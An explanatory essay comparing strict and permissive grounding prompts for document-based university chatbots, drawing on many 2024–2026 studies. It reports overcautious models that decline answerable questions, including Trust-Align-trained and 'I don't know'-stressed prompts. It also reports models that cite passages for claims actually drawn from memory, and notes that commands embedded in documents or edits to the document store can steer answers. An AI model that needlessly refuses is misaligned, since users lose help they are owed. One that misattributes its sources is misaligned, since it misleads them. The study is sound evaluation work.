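| Marked-off passages | Start of passages. Passage 1, Physics regulation, March 2026: "Master's students must demonstrate proficiency in English within 18 months." End of passages. | Separates the regulation from the instructions, and shows its programme and version |
| Question | Student's question: How long do I have to prove my English? | Shows the model what to answer |

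The rule for declining gives the model something to write when the documents don't contain an answer. Without it, a guess may still be the most probable continuation, even if the prompt forbids outside knowledge. A fixed reply also lets the software recognise a declined question and forward it to staff.

Small changes in the wording of this rule affect what the model may answer. The prompt in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* requires the reply "Not found in context" whenever the answer is "not explicitly stated". If the model followed this literally, it would have to decline when a physics student asked whether 20 months is too late, because the regulation contains only the number 18. The specimen's wording, "do not support an answer", allows the model to compare the two numbers but also leaves more room for bad inferences.

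Marking off the passages is useful because regulations contain many commands ("submit the form by 1 March"), which the model could otherwise mistake for instructions from the operator. But the marks are only text, so a command inside a passage can still influence the answer.

The citation line is equally weak. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) calls it a "soft" instruction because nothing forces the model to follow it. Asking for a single source per sentence also discourages answers that combine several passages, according to the paper, so the specimen asks for every passage.

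### More text for the model to weigh

Nothing in the software enforces the restriction either. If $r$ stands for the instructions, $z$ for the passages and $x$ for the question, the model calculates the probability of an answer $y$ as

$$p_\theta(y \mid r, z, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which the instructions leave unchanged. Suppose that, with the physics rule in the prompt but no restriction, the model answers "18 months" 95% of the time and "12 months" 4% of the time. A restriction might change this to 99% and 0.5%. (These figures are invented.) Over 10,000 such questions, the number of students who hear "12 months" falls from 400 to 50, but the wrong answer stays possible.

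*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the remembered answers remain available. The researchers gave two small models sentences such as "The capital of France is Tokyo", with an instruction to use the document. While the models wrote their answers, the researchers shifted some of the models' internal numbers towards the values they have when the document is irrelevant. With the instruction still in the prompt, 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's switched from the document's version to the remembered one. Random shifts of the same size switched at most 4.1% of answers.

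Removing a model's knowledge requires training a different model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on data in which placeholders replaced the names of people, places and events, so that the models had little chance to link facts to names. An institution that rents a GPT-class model cannot do this. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that a model that declines to answer may still hold recoverable knowledge, so a refusal does not prove ignorance.

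### Strict and permissive prompts compared

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) measured what the restriction changes by putting 125 questions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompts contained facts from Wikidata, a public database, written as triples such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo found the triples that lead to each answer with the correct database query, not a search component, and added other facts about nearby entities to bring the total to 50 triples.

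The strict prompt told the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and had no rule for declining. The permissive prompt asked it to use the information "along with your own knowledge". Canedo scored the answers with F1, which compares words:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{words shared with the correct answer}}{\text{words in the answer}+\text{words in the correct answer}}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and an answer with no correct word scores 0. The averages were:

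| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Freer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Wrong (another question's facts) | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

With no facts supplied, the strict prompt cut the score to less than an eighth, and a reworded strict prompt cut it further, to 0.019. Canedo's summary attributes the 0.299 to the permissive prompt, but it came from a third prompt that simply asked the models to answer "to the best of your knowledge". It therefore roughly measures what the models remembered when the prompt didn't restrict them.

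A restricted chatbot should ideally score 0 without facts, because even a correct answer would be a grounding violation. By that standard, 0.035 is quite good. But F1 is 0 whether a model declines to answer or invents something false, so the score doesn't show how often the models made things up. Canedo takes the score of 0.005 with wrong facts as a sign that the models mostly declined to answer.

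The permissive prompt's score of 0.231 with wrong facts came almost entirely from the models' memory. The score was 0.551 on questions the models could answer without being given any facts, and 0.006 on the rest. Most questions about a university's internal deadlines would belong to the second group, so an operator should not rely on the model's memory when a search fails.

### Why the cost of strictness is still uncertain

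Canedo concludes that the experiment cannot measure whether strictness reduces accuracy when the facts are correct, although the first row of the table seems to show a slight reduction. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", followed by the facts used, while the permissive prompt let the models write as they liked, usually in full sentences. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and, if it found none, tried to read the free text.

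That second attempt recovered 76 replies, all from the permissive condition. On the same stored replies, strictness lowered the score by 0.045 with the second attempt switched on and raised it by 0.039 with it switched off. Both results were statistically significant. More data would not settle whether strictness helps, because the sign depends on how the program parses the replies. F1 also penalises full sentences. If the correct answer is "12 months", the reply "12 months" scores 1, but "Master's students have 12 months from enrolment" scores 0.44.

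A valid test would have to request the same format under both prompts and check that the scorer reads both sets of replies equally well. It would also have to vary the restriction and the list of facts separately, because a required format can affect the answers. When Canedo asked for the evidence before the answer, the share of cited facts that were in the prompt rose by 0.028, but F1 fell by 0.021.

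A similar mismatch had led Canedo to an earlier finding, now retracted, that supplying facts made answers to harder questions worse. Models with facts got the strict prompt and models without them got the plain request, so only the models without facts were free to use their memory. In that comparison, facts seemed to lower the score by 0.082 on questions that need three linked facts and by 0.338 on questions that need four. When both groups got the strict prompt, facts raised the score by 0.268 and 0.147 respectively. The last figure rests on 12 questions and is inconclusive, so facts may still sometimes make answers worse.

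To measure what document passages contribute, an operator also has to keep the rest of the prompt the same with and without them. The restriction probably has a similar effect on passages as on triples, since both reach the model as ordinary text. The size of the effect may well differ, because a regulation has exceptions and cross-references, whereas a triple gives a single fact. A document chatbot also rarely sends a prompt without passages, because a top-k search seldom returns nothing.

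The wrong-facts test resembles a failed search, but one that is easy for a model to recognize, because Canedo's wrong triples came from an unrelated question. A failed search for the physics deadline might return the computer science deadline, and a model that declines in the first case may not do so in the second. Canedo also found that replacing every triple except those leading to the answer with unrelated ones changed F1 by only 0.003. That suggests unrelated passages do little harm, but the test did not include near-identical rules, so the result may not apply to them.

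In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems, using text passages and asking for short answers throughout, which brings them closer to the comparison that Canedo could not make. When the passages were correct, average accuracy on a set of trivia questions differed by at most half a percentage point between the strict and permissive prompts in each group of models. However, the strict prompt made the documents the primary source rather than the only one, so a complete ban on other knowledge could reduce accuracy more.

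### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

Studies of such conflicts seem to disagree badly. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that results like these depend on the situation, and distinguishes three:

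- The model sees only the document. How convincing the text is then matters most. Longpre and colleagues had swapped names in existing passages, which left clues to the original, while Xie and colleagues used fluent new text.
- The model has already given its own answer and then sees a document that contradicts it. It resists more if the fact is well known.
- The prompt specifies which source to use. This has the largest effect of all.

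Jeripity Venkata tested this with questions such as "Who directed Supercock?" and a one-sentence document containing a false answer. The first two situations used 450 questions and the third 100. The share of answers that followed the document, in percent, was:

| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
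| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

It is safer to read the fourth column as "close to 100%", because a note elsewhere in the paper puts these rates at 91% or more. Most models followed the lone document almost as often without any instruction, so the restriction could raise the rate only slightly. It may matter more in a long conversation. If the chatbot has already told a student "12 months" from memory, that answer stays in the prompt, and the model may repeat it even after a later search finds the right rule. Claude followed the contradicting document in 95.3% of such cases for obscure facts but only 71.7% for famous ones. Jeripity Venkata did not test whether a restriction would make a model follow the document instead of its earlier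 answer.

With longer texts, models follow a false statement far less often. Zhou and colleagues changed one statement in an otherwise intact passage and counted how often a model gave up an answer it had got right without documents. On the trivia questions, seven commercial models adopted the false answer about 22% of the time under the strict prompt and about 10% under the permissive one. Across all 15 systems and three question sets, the average gap between the prompts was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. The adoption rates are well below 100%, probably because the rest of the passage can make one false statement look odd and because this strict prompt was milder.

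That gap counts as harm in a trivia test, but it could be an advantage for questions about a university's own rules, because the regulation is usually right and the model's memory is a guess based on other universities. Zhou and colleagues did not find clear evidence of this benefit in a smaller test with two models. The strict prompt led to more false answers from altered passages, but it did not clearly help the models correct their own mistakes when the passages were right. The models may already have relied on the passages where they knew little, even under the permissive prompt.

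Artificial conflicts like these may also make the problem look more common than it is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that such conflicts are rare in text that a search actually retrieves, and that models resist real passages less than invented ones. Augenstein's group also found that passages were less persuasive about facts that change often than about facts that never change. Deadlines change, but a model can resist a new deadline only if it has learned an old one, which is unlikely for the rules of a single degree programme.

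### Do models ignore the evidence they receive?

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, seem to find that models often disobey the instruction to use only the documents. They split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 sub-questions, or facets, and retrieved five passages for each. Three smaller models then answered every facet under a strict prompt with a rule for declining, under a permissive prompt, and with no passages at all. They classed the retrieved evidence as "overridden" for 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the facets from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. They classed evidence as missing for only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively.

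These figures depend on what "overridden" means. Elchafei and colleagues describe it as a model ignoring relevant evidence in favour of its memory, but they assign the label when the strict prompt fails and one of the others succeeds. In their worked example, the facet is which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game. The best chunk had a similarity score of 0.82, which they count as strong retrieval. The model declined to answer under the strict prompt but named Billy Vessels, the expected answer, under the permissive one. The study's own check found no support for that answer in any chunk (a score of 0.00).

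In that example, the strict prompt worked as intended. The search found text on the right topic but without the answer, so the model declined to answer. By the standards of a restricted chatbot, the search failed and the permissive answer was a grounding violation. The study's low figures for missing evidence are unreliable because a top-5 search will nearly always return something on the topic.

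In other "overridden" cases, the check found strong support in the passages for the permissive answer, which suggests that the strict prompt made the model decline or fail although the answer was there. In still others, the check found that the passages strongly contradicted the permissive answer, and only these cases clearly show a model answering against its evidence. The study does not report how many overridden facets are of each kind.

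The two studies are therefore compatible. Jeripity Venkata's documents always stated an answer, and the models nearly always adopted it when told to use only the document. Many of Elchafei and colleagues' passages probably did not contain the answer, and in those cases the prompt largely determined whether the model declined to answer or answered from memory. The studies also tested different models, so it remains unclear whether newer models would ignore good evidence as often as the smaller ones did.

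The same distinction helps explain why strict prompts sometimes did worse than no retrieval. On complex medical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.176 with the strict prompt, 0.340 without passages and 0.357 with the permissive prompt. A refusal to answer scores 0 even when the passages lack the answer, while a correct answer from memory gets full marks. On questions that link facts from two documents, however, the strict prompt scored higher than no retrieval, 0.561 to 0.476.

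F1 distorts this comparison as well. For the full question about the Sugar Bowl player, the model gave the right name both with the permissive prompt and without passages. Its two-sentence answer with the permissive prompt scored 0.16, while its answer without passages, just "Billy Vessels", scored 1.

### The case for a freer prompt

The results still give reasons to use a permissive prompt. On average it scored higher than the strict one for all three models, and in the tests by Canedo and by Zhou and colleagues it gave some protection against wrong facts. It can also make answers more helpful. If a student asks what a proficiency certificate is and the regulations don't explain it, a chatbot completely barred from using outside knowledge has to decline, though almost any general model could answer.

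However, giving the model both sources doesn't ensure that it uses the better one. In another example from Elchafei and colleagues, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" to a question about an Ottoman official's descent when it had no passages. With passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered "Bosnian". About 30% of questions got worse answers under the permissive prompt than under the strict one, even though the permissive prompt had the better average. The higher averages come from public knowledge, which is of little use for a question about a local deadline.

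A compromise is to let the model use both the documents and its own knowledge but have it label which is which. The answer might give the deadline with its passage number and then add, under "General information", what a proficiency certificate usually is. *CiteEval* (2025) uses a finer version of this scheme to evaluate answers. It sorts sentences by whether they repeat the question, have support in the retrieved passages, follow from earlier sentences, or rest only on the model's own knowledge.

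This helps students only if the labels are right. Afendulev and colleagues found that models could usually tell the two sources apart in very simple cases, such as a one-sentence document about a capital city. The label depended on traces left in the model's internal state while it answered. Replacing or removing the document afterward never changed the label, so the model did not decide by rereading the document. But those traces might record only that a suitable document was available, not that the model used it. Nobody has established how reliable such labels are with ordinary retrieved passages.

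A chatbot may cite a passage for a claim that it drew from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, that value must have come from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims carried a citation, about the same share as the other claims, so a user could not tell them apart by checking for a citation.

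Abbas and colleagues also tried an automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim, but it did no better than chance at spotting claims the model had made from memory. They argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) raises the related objection that these checks show only whether a source could support a claim, not whether the source caused the model to make it.

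But in this experiment, for the one model where Abbas and colleagues report the comparison, none of the 35 passages cited for remembered values contained the value. For claims that did come from the passages, 96.5% of the citations led to a passage with the right value. Searching the cited passage for the number would therefore have caught all 35, with few false alarms. The same check is easy to apply to deadlines and fees, although it would miss a wrong answer of "12 months" if the passage gives that figure for a different degree.

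For a university, it is probably best to restrict statements about its own rules, dates and amounts to what the documents say, and to allow general explanations in a separate part of the answer. The software can produce that part with a second call to the model that includes no passages. The label "General information" is then correct however the model would describe its sources. The second call adds some cost, and its prompt still has to forbid statements about the university.

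### What the instruction cannot reach

The restriction takes effect only after the search has chosen the passages, so it cannot prevent an answer based on a rule from the wrong programme. Asking the model to check whether a passage applies to the student helps only if the prompt states both the student's programme and the programme the passage covers. In Canedo's tests, models that received wrong facts did not point out the errors.

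The strict prompt also makes the model more likely to repeat mistakes in the documents, such as when someone in the graduate office types "8 months" instead of "18". Canedo therefore recommends controls on who can write to the document store, comparable to those on the prompt. His experiment had no attacker, but a person who can edit a document can change the chatbot's answers without changing its instructions.

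The instruction allows the model to use old and new versions of a regulation equally. An operator can add "prefer the most recent passage", but that works only if the search has returned both versions with their dates, and it gives the wrong version to students who are still under the older one. Unless the software puts today's date in the prompt, the model also cannot reliably tell whether a rule that starts "next March" is already in force.

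## When the documents do not contain the answer

Suppose a student asks how to appeal against a rejected scholarship application, and nobody has uploaded the procedure. A top-k search still returns the closest chunks, perhaps one on scholarship dates and one on appeals against exam grades. The chatbot should decline to answer, but it may build an answer from those chunks or from its training data. It can also decline a question that its passages do answer. Reducing one error usually increases the other, so the right amount of caution depends on how much harm each error does.

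### When an answer is worth the risk

Do Rosario and colleagues express these costs as a score. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points, and declining scores 0. (Here $k$ is a penalty, not the number of chunks in a search.) The average score is

$$Q=\Pr[\text{correct}]-k\,\Pr[\text{wrong}]$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it earns $p-k(1-p)$ points on average. Answering is at least as good as declining when this is not negative:

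$$p-k(1-p)\ \ge\ 0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,(1+k)\ \ge\ k\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ \ge\ \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With $k=4$, the threshold is 0.8. An answer that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.5 points on average, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.5. With $k=0$, the threshold is 0, so guessing never lowers the score. Most accuracy tests are scored this way, and Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that such tests lead models to guess.

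For a fee deadline, $k$ should be much higher than 4. Suppose a correct answer saves the student an email to the fees office, worth about $5, while a wrong one leads to a late fee of $200. Then $k$ is 40 and the threshold is 40/41, or about 0.976. For a question about library closing time, a wrong answer might lead only to a wasted walk, also valued at $5, so $k$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A chatbot with 90% confidence in each answer should therefore answer the library question and decline the fee question.

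The score has no penalty for declining, but some students will give up instead of writing to the office. If declining loses $d$ points, the threshold falls to $(k-d)/(k+1)$. With $k=4$ and $d=1$, it is 0.6. A refusal that gives the right office and its email address lowers $d$, which raises the threshold again.

A harder problem is that nobody knows $p$. An operator could ask the model how confident it is, but *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave the highest possible confidence for more than 73% of their responses, although only 40–69% were right. In practice, operators influence the decision indirectly, through the choice of model, the prompt and extra checks.

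### Three commercial systems and 18 missing answers

In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues asked three commercial systems 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. They had collected one web document per question and uploaded the full set to every system. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 did not contain the answer. They kept those questions as a test, since a system that relies on its documents should decline all 18. The three repeats gave 54 trials per system.

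| System | Language model | Declined (all questions) | Correct when answering | Absent-answer trials answered | Score at $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI vector store | gpt-5.4 | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | 0.862 |
| Gemini File Search | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | 0.767 |
| No documents | gpt-5.4 | 16.0% | 34.0% | – | −1.933 |

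The three systems were about equally accurate when they answered. They differed mainly in whether they answered questions whose answers were not in the documents. Gemini's system answered almost all of these, and 33 of its 53 answers were true. A plain accuracy test counts those 33 as correct, and by that measure Gemini's system came first, with 96.8% of all questions correct. The score in the table counts them as wrong because they are grounding violations.

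The overall scores understate this difference because only 1.8% of the questions lacked an answer in the store. The share is probably much higher for a university chatbot, since students don't know what the university has uploaded. If it were 20% and the systems otherwise behaved as they did in the test, OpenAI's system would score about 0.54, CustomGPT.ai's about 0.50 and Gemini's about −0.08, slightly below the 0 that a chatbot would score by declining every question.

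These results should be treated with caution because Do Rosario and his co-authors were testing their own company's product, CustomGPT.ai, against two competitors. They disclose this and released their records, and their product did not rank first on the main score. The test also used only 18 questions, which were not designed for this purpose. Asking each one three times adds little information, so the small gap between OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's systems is not meaningful. The gap between those two and Gemini's is too large to be due to chance, even with so few questions.

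The systems also received different prompts. The OpenAI and Gemini systems were instructed to stay within the documents and given a phrase for declining. The team could not send such a message with each question on CustomGPT.ai's platform, and the standing instruction there lacked the phrase, which the team noticed only afterwards. This probably put CustomGPT.ai's system at a disadvantage. Gemini's system answered 53 of 54 trials even though its prompt included the phrase for declining. The team had written a stricter prompt but did not use it, so the test doesn't show how much the stricter wording would have helped.

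### More searching, fewer refusals

A larger test comes from Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*. They used the wiki of the video game Minecraft, which keeps dated versions of its pages. Their store held the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of their 1,000 questions, 700 had an answer in the store, and 300 asked about things the wiki described only later, such as the protection that copper horse armour gives. They tested 27 models, some of them both with and without a reasoning step before the answer, which made 40 configurations. The averages were:

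| | No search | One search (5 chunks) | Up to two further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Answerable questions attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Models were much better at recognising that they lacked the answer after one search, probably because the passages showed what was missing. Gemma 4 31B, for example, declined to answer the horse armour question and explained that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond variants.

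Further searches undid part of that gain and barely improved accuracy. When asked about the "Sulfur Cube", a creature added to the game after the cut-off, the model GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer after one search. After more searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube and answered that this creature was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'". A university chatbot could similarly confuse a new degree programme, whose rules are not in the store yet, with an older programme that has a similar name.

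Several things changed at once in the repeated searches, so it is uncertain what lowered correct refusals. The extra text may be part of the cause, because fetching ten chunks instead of five in a single search also lowered correct refusals, from 56.8% to 51.7% across 11 models. Another possible reason is that when the model rated its passages insufficient, the software searched again instead of declining. Exact-match searches might avoid the problem because they can return nothing, and they led to more refusals than hybrid searches in tests by Zeng and colleagues. The follow-up searches in Thakur and colleagues' test were hybrid, so they always returned something.

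Reranking and query rewriting seemed to reduce correct refusals too, but the evidence is weaker. Across 12 models, the correct refusal rate was 54.7% with plain hybrid search, 52.5% with either addition and 49.8% with both. For individual models, only 3 of 60 comparisons with plain hybrid search were statistically significant. Keyword search alone had the highest rate, 59.4%, but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions from 70.1% to about 66%. Finding more closely related text helps with answerable questions, but it may also make a wrong answer to an unanswerable one look better supported.

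Background details in a question had a similar effect. Each question began with a short story, such as a player riding across the plains, and for 71% of the unanswerable questions the search returned a passage about the story that did not contain the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the stories, correct refusals rose from 50.9% to 57.4% across 10 models. Students often explain their situation before they ask, so a test that uses only short questions without background will probably overstate how often a chatbot correctly refuses.

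The choice of model mattered more than any of these settings. With one search, Gemma 4 31B without the reasoning step declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next declined 13.0% of the unanswerable questions. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how well it did.

### Denying that the thing exists

When the documents did not contain the answer, some models denied that the thing asked about existed. Asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and therefore gives 0 armour points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and do not count it as a correct refusal, because something missing from an old set of documents may still exist. Such denials made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions after one search and 17.5% after further searches.

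For a student, a denial can be worse than an ordinary refusal. A student told "this scholarship does not exist" probably won't apply, while one told "I could not find this scholarship in the regulations" may still write to the office. Software that looks for a fixed refusal phrase can also mistake denials for ordinary refusals, because some models gave the phrase and then added a denial.

If denials count as correct refusals, the averages rise to 49.5% without a search, 70.2% with one search and 63.9% with several. The order of the three setups stays the same, but some models score much higher. The share of questions correctly declined rises from 35.1% to 73.9% for the Qwen3.5 models, but only from 69.7% to 72.0% for Command A.

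An operator can add a line to the prompt saying that the documents may be incomplete or out of date, and that the model must not conclude something doesn't exist just because the documents don't mention it. This seems sensible, but Thakur and colleagues did not test it.

### The same questions under a data-only instruction

The main prompt in the Minecraft test let models use their own knowledge as well as the passages, which generally leads to more answers from memory. The results therefore don't show how a restricted chatbot would behave. In an appendix, Thakur and colleagues also tried a prompt that allowed only the supplied text. They tested nine configurations of six models on 243 of the unanswerable questions and 299 answerable ones, with only one chunk per question.

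With this prompt, models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under the main prompt. However, the single chunk in the prompt was the one the question was based on in only 46% of cases. In most of the other 54%, a restricted chatbot should decline, because the answer is in the store but not in its prompt.

At the top of the range, a configuration that declined 78% of the questions must have declined at least 24% of all questions despite having the right chunk, which is about half of the questions for which it had that chunk. At the bottom, one that declined 33% must have answered at least 21% of all questions without the right chunk. Some of those answers may have been supported by another chunk, but the rest were grounding violations.

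At least in this small test, the data-only instruction makes models decline when the text lacks the answer. It also makes them decline when the search fails to find the relevant passage. A restricted chatbot should do this, but students will often be told it can't help, and the only real remedy is better retrieval.

### The price of caution

Muhamed and colleagues tested models on passages that were supplied but defective. They took 100 questions that all the leading models in their study could answer from a Wikipedia passage, then had language models alter the question or the passage. Some changes were slight and left the question answerable. Others removed the needed fact, introduced a contradiction, or made the question rest on a false assumption. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable ones.

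That 60% does not predict how GPT-4o would handle ordinary regulations, because even the answerable cases had been altered to make them slightly confusing. Across the models tested, though, those that answered fewer questions they should have refused tended to refuse more answerable ones (a correlation of −0.78).

Models were also poor at identifying why they should refuse. The best model with a single passage, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of cases. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and no model exceeded 47.4%. The models often reported missing information when the problem was something else. The reason matters to a student, who might ask for a ruling if told that the regulations contradict each other, but look elsewhere if told that the chatbot could not find the answer.

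Changing only the wording of a prompt can make a model more cautious. In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) tested several prompts with Llama 3.3 70B on questions about retrieved web pages. The base prompt already allowed the model to apologise if the pages did not help. A second prompt rewrote the reasoning steps and emphasised saying "I don't know" when the information was insufficient. A third kept the rewritten steps but dropped that emphasis.

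| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 69.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Rewritten steps, stress on "I don't know" | 63.2% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| Rewritten steps, no stress | 69.2% | 18.7% | 12.1% |

The third prompt's results are almost the same as the base prompt's, so the stress on "I don't know" caused the change. Compared with the base prompt, that stress removed 6.7 correct answers and 2.9 wrong ones per hundred questions, so about 70% of the answers it removed were correct. By the rule above, removing them is worthwhile only if the threshold is higher than 0.7, which requires $k$ to be above about 2.3.

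The cautious prompt was also not very good at choosing what to decline. Of the answers it removed, 70% were correct. Declining at random would have made that 79%, the share of all answers under the base prompt that were correct. At $k=4$, the base prompt scores −0.04 and the cautious prompt scores 0.01, hardly better than a chatbot that never answers. At the fee deadline's $k$ of 40, both would score far below zero. If a university's chatbot performed like this, staff should write and check the answers about fees themselves.

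Some models handle the trade-off much better than others. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote 54 questions about invented companies and products, so that no model could answer from memory. They then removed the supporting passages to make 54 unanswerable versions, and added six questions with contradictory or cut-off passages. They ran everything in Japanese and in English. Averaged over the two languages, the results for five of the 15 models were:

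| Model | Correctly declined | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 88.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also declined about four times as many answerable ones as GPT-5. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both kinds of question, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is careful, since it may be failing to find or combine the facts. With only 54 answerable questions in each language, a difference of one or two points is not meaningful, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5 is large enough to matter.

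Claude Sonnet 4 declined 14.8% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37.0% of the same questions in English. A university that serves students in Portuguese and English should therefore test its chatbot in both languages.

Document preparation can also cause needless refusals. When a large table spanned several chunks and the software shuffled them, models often declined to answer, even though every chunk included the column headings. Keeping chunks in their original order may prevent some of these refusals.

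### A separate check before answering

An operator can have a separate model check whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question before the main model writes a response. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. The checking model doesn't need to know the correct answer in advance, so it can work on live questions.

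One example asks which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but the text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages count as insufficient. If a question is ambiguous, the passages have to distinguish its possible meanings and answer each one. For example, a rule that gives one English deadline for master's students and another for doctoral students would be sufficient for a student who doesn't mention a degree, since the answer can state both.

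Joren and colleagues tested checkers, which judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question, on 115 difficult cases labelled by people. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, was right in 93% of them. The published rates imply that it wrongly passed 4 of 53 insufficient cases and wrongly rejected 4 of 62 sufficient ones. At those rates, if 200 out of 1,000 questions lacked an answer in the retrieved passages, about 15 of them would pass the check, and the chatbot would needlessly decline about 52 of the other 800. The answering model could still decline some of the 15, but probably a smaller share than usual, because passages that mislead one model often mislead another.

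The check needs an extra model call for every question. A smaller model, with 24 billion parameters, was right in 88% of cases, so an operator can save money by using it but will get more errors.

Joren and colleagues combined the check for sufficient passages with the model's confidence and let the operator set how readily the system declines. The share of correct answers among those given rose by 2–10%. They did not decline every time the check failed because the models they tested, which are now old, still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient passages, and a strict rule would have thrown those answers away. A restricted chatbot has less reason to make this compromise, because those correct answers would be grounding violations, so its software can send the refusal whenever the check fails.

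The check does not determine whether a passage is the right one. Passages can meet the definition of sufficient and still support a wrong answer, such as a deadline from a repealed regulation.

The design in the Minecraft test also asked a model whether its passages were sufficient, but it correctly refused less often. The software's next step after a "no" therefore matters. If it searches again, it should limit the number of attempts, repeat the check on the new passages, and decline to answer if those are also insufficient.

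### Similarity cut-offs

A safeguard that takes less computation is to decline, without calling the language model, when no chunk reaches a minimum similarity score. This works for questions far from anything in the store, such as a request for a pizza recipe. It is much less reliable for the scholarship appeal question, because the score measures closeness of topic and the store has passages about scholarships and about other appeals.

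In the toy document store, a cut-off high enough to reject the chunk about courses also rejected the large chunk containing the answer. Raising the cut-off therefore only replaces unsupported answers with needless refusals.

Operators also can't copy a cut-off from another system. The Ho Chi Minh City admissions chatbot's minimum of 0.8 would exclude the correct sentence in OpenAI's moon example, which scores 0.65. Scores from reciprocal rank fusion are even less suitable for a cut-off, because a chunk that comes first in both lists always scores 2/61, or about 0.033, however poor the match. So in a hybrid search, the software has to apply the cut-off to the cosine similarities before it merges the lists.

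The commercial test seems to offer some support for declining after an empty search. CustomGPT.ai's system declined 289 times when the answer was in the store, and 258 of those replies had no citations, which Do Rosario and colleagues take to mean that the search had found nothing. But a reply that declines has little to cite, so the citations may be missing because the system declined, not because the search found nothing.

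To choose a cut-off, an operator can collect questions whose answers are in the store and questions whose answers are not, record the highest similarity for each question, and then try several cut-offs to find the one with the best score for the chosen $k$. If the two groups' similarities overlap heavily, as they probably will for regulations, the safest choice is to use a low cut-off that removes only off-topic questions and run a sufficiency check on the rest.

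### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train models to decline. Thakur and colleagues tested two models from Trust-Align, a project that trains models to answer only from retrieved documents. The training raised correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3% for the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The larger model changed in much the same way.

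The test puts Trust-Align at a slight disadvantage because it also gives credit for correct answers from memory, but this explains only a small part of the loss. The search returned the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so the model must have declined many questions whose answers were in its prompt.

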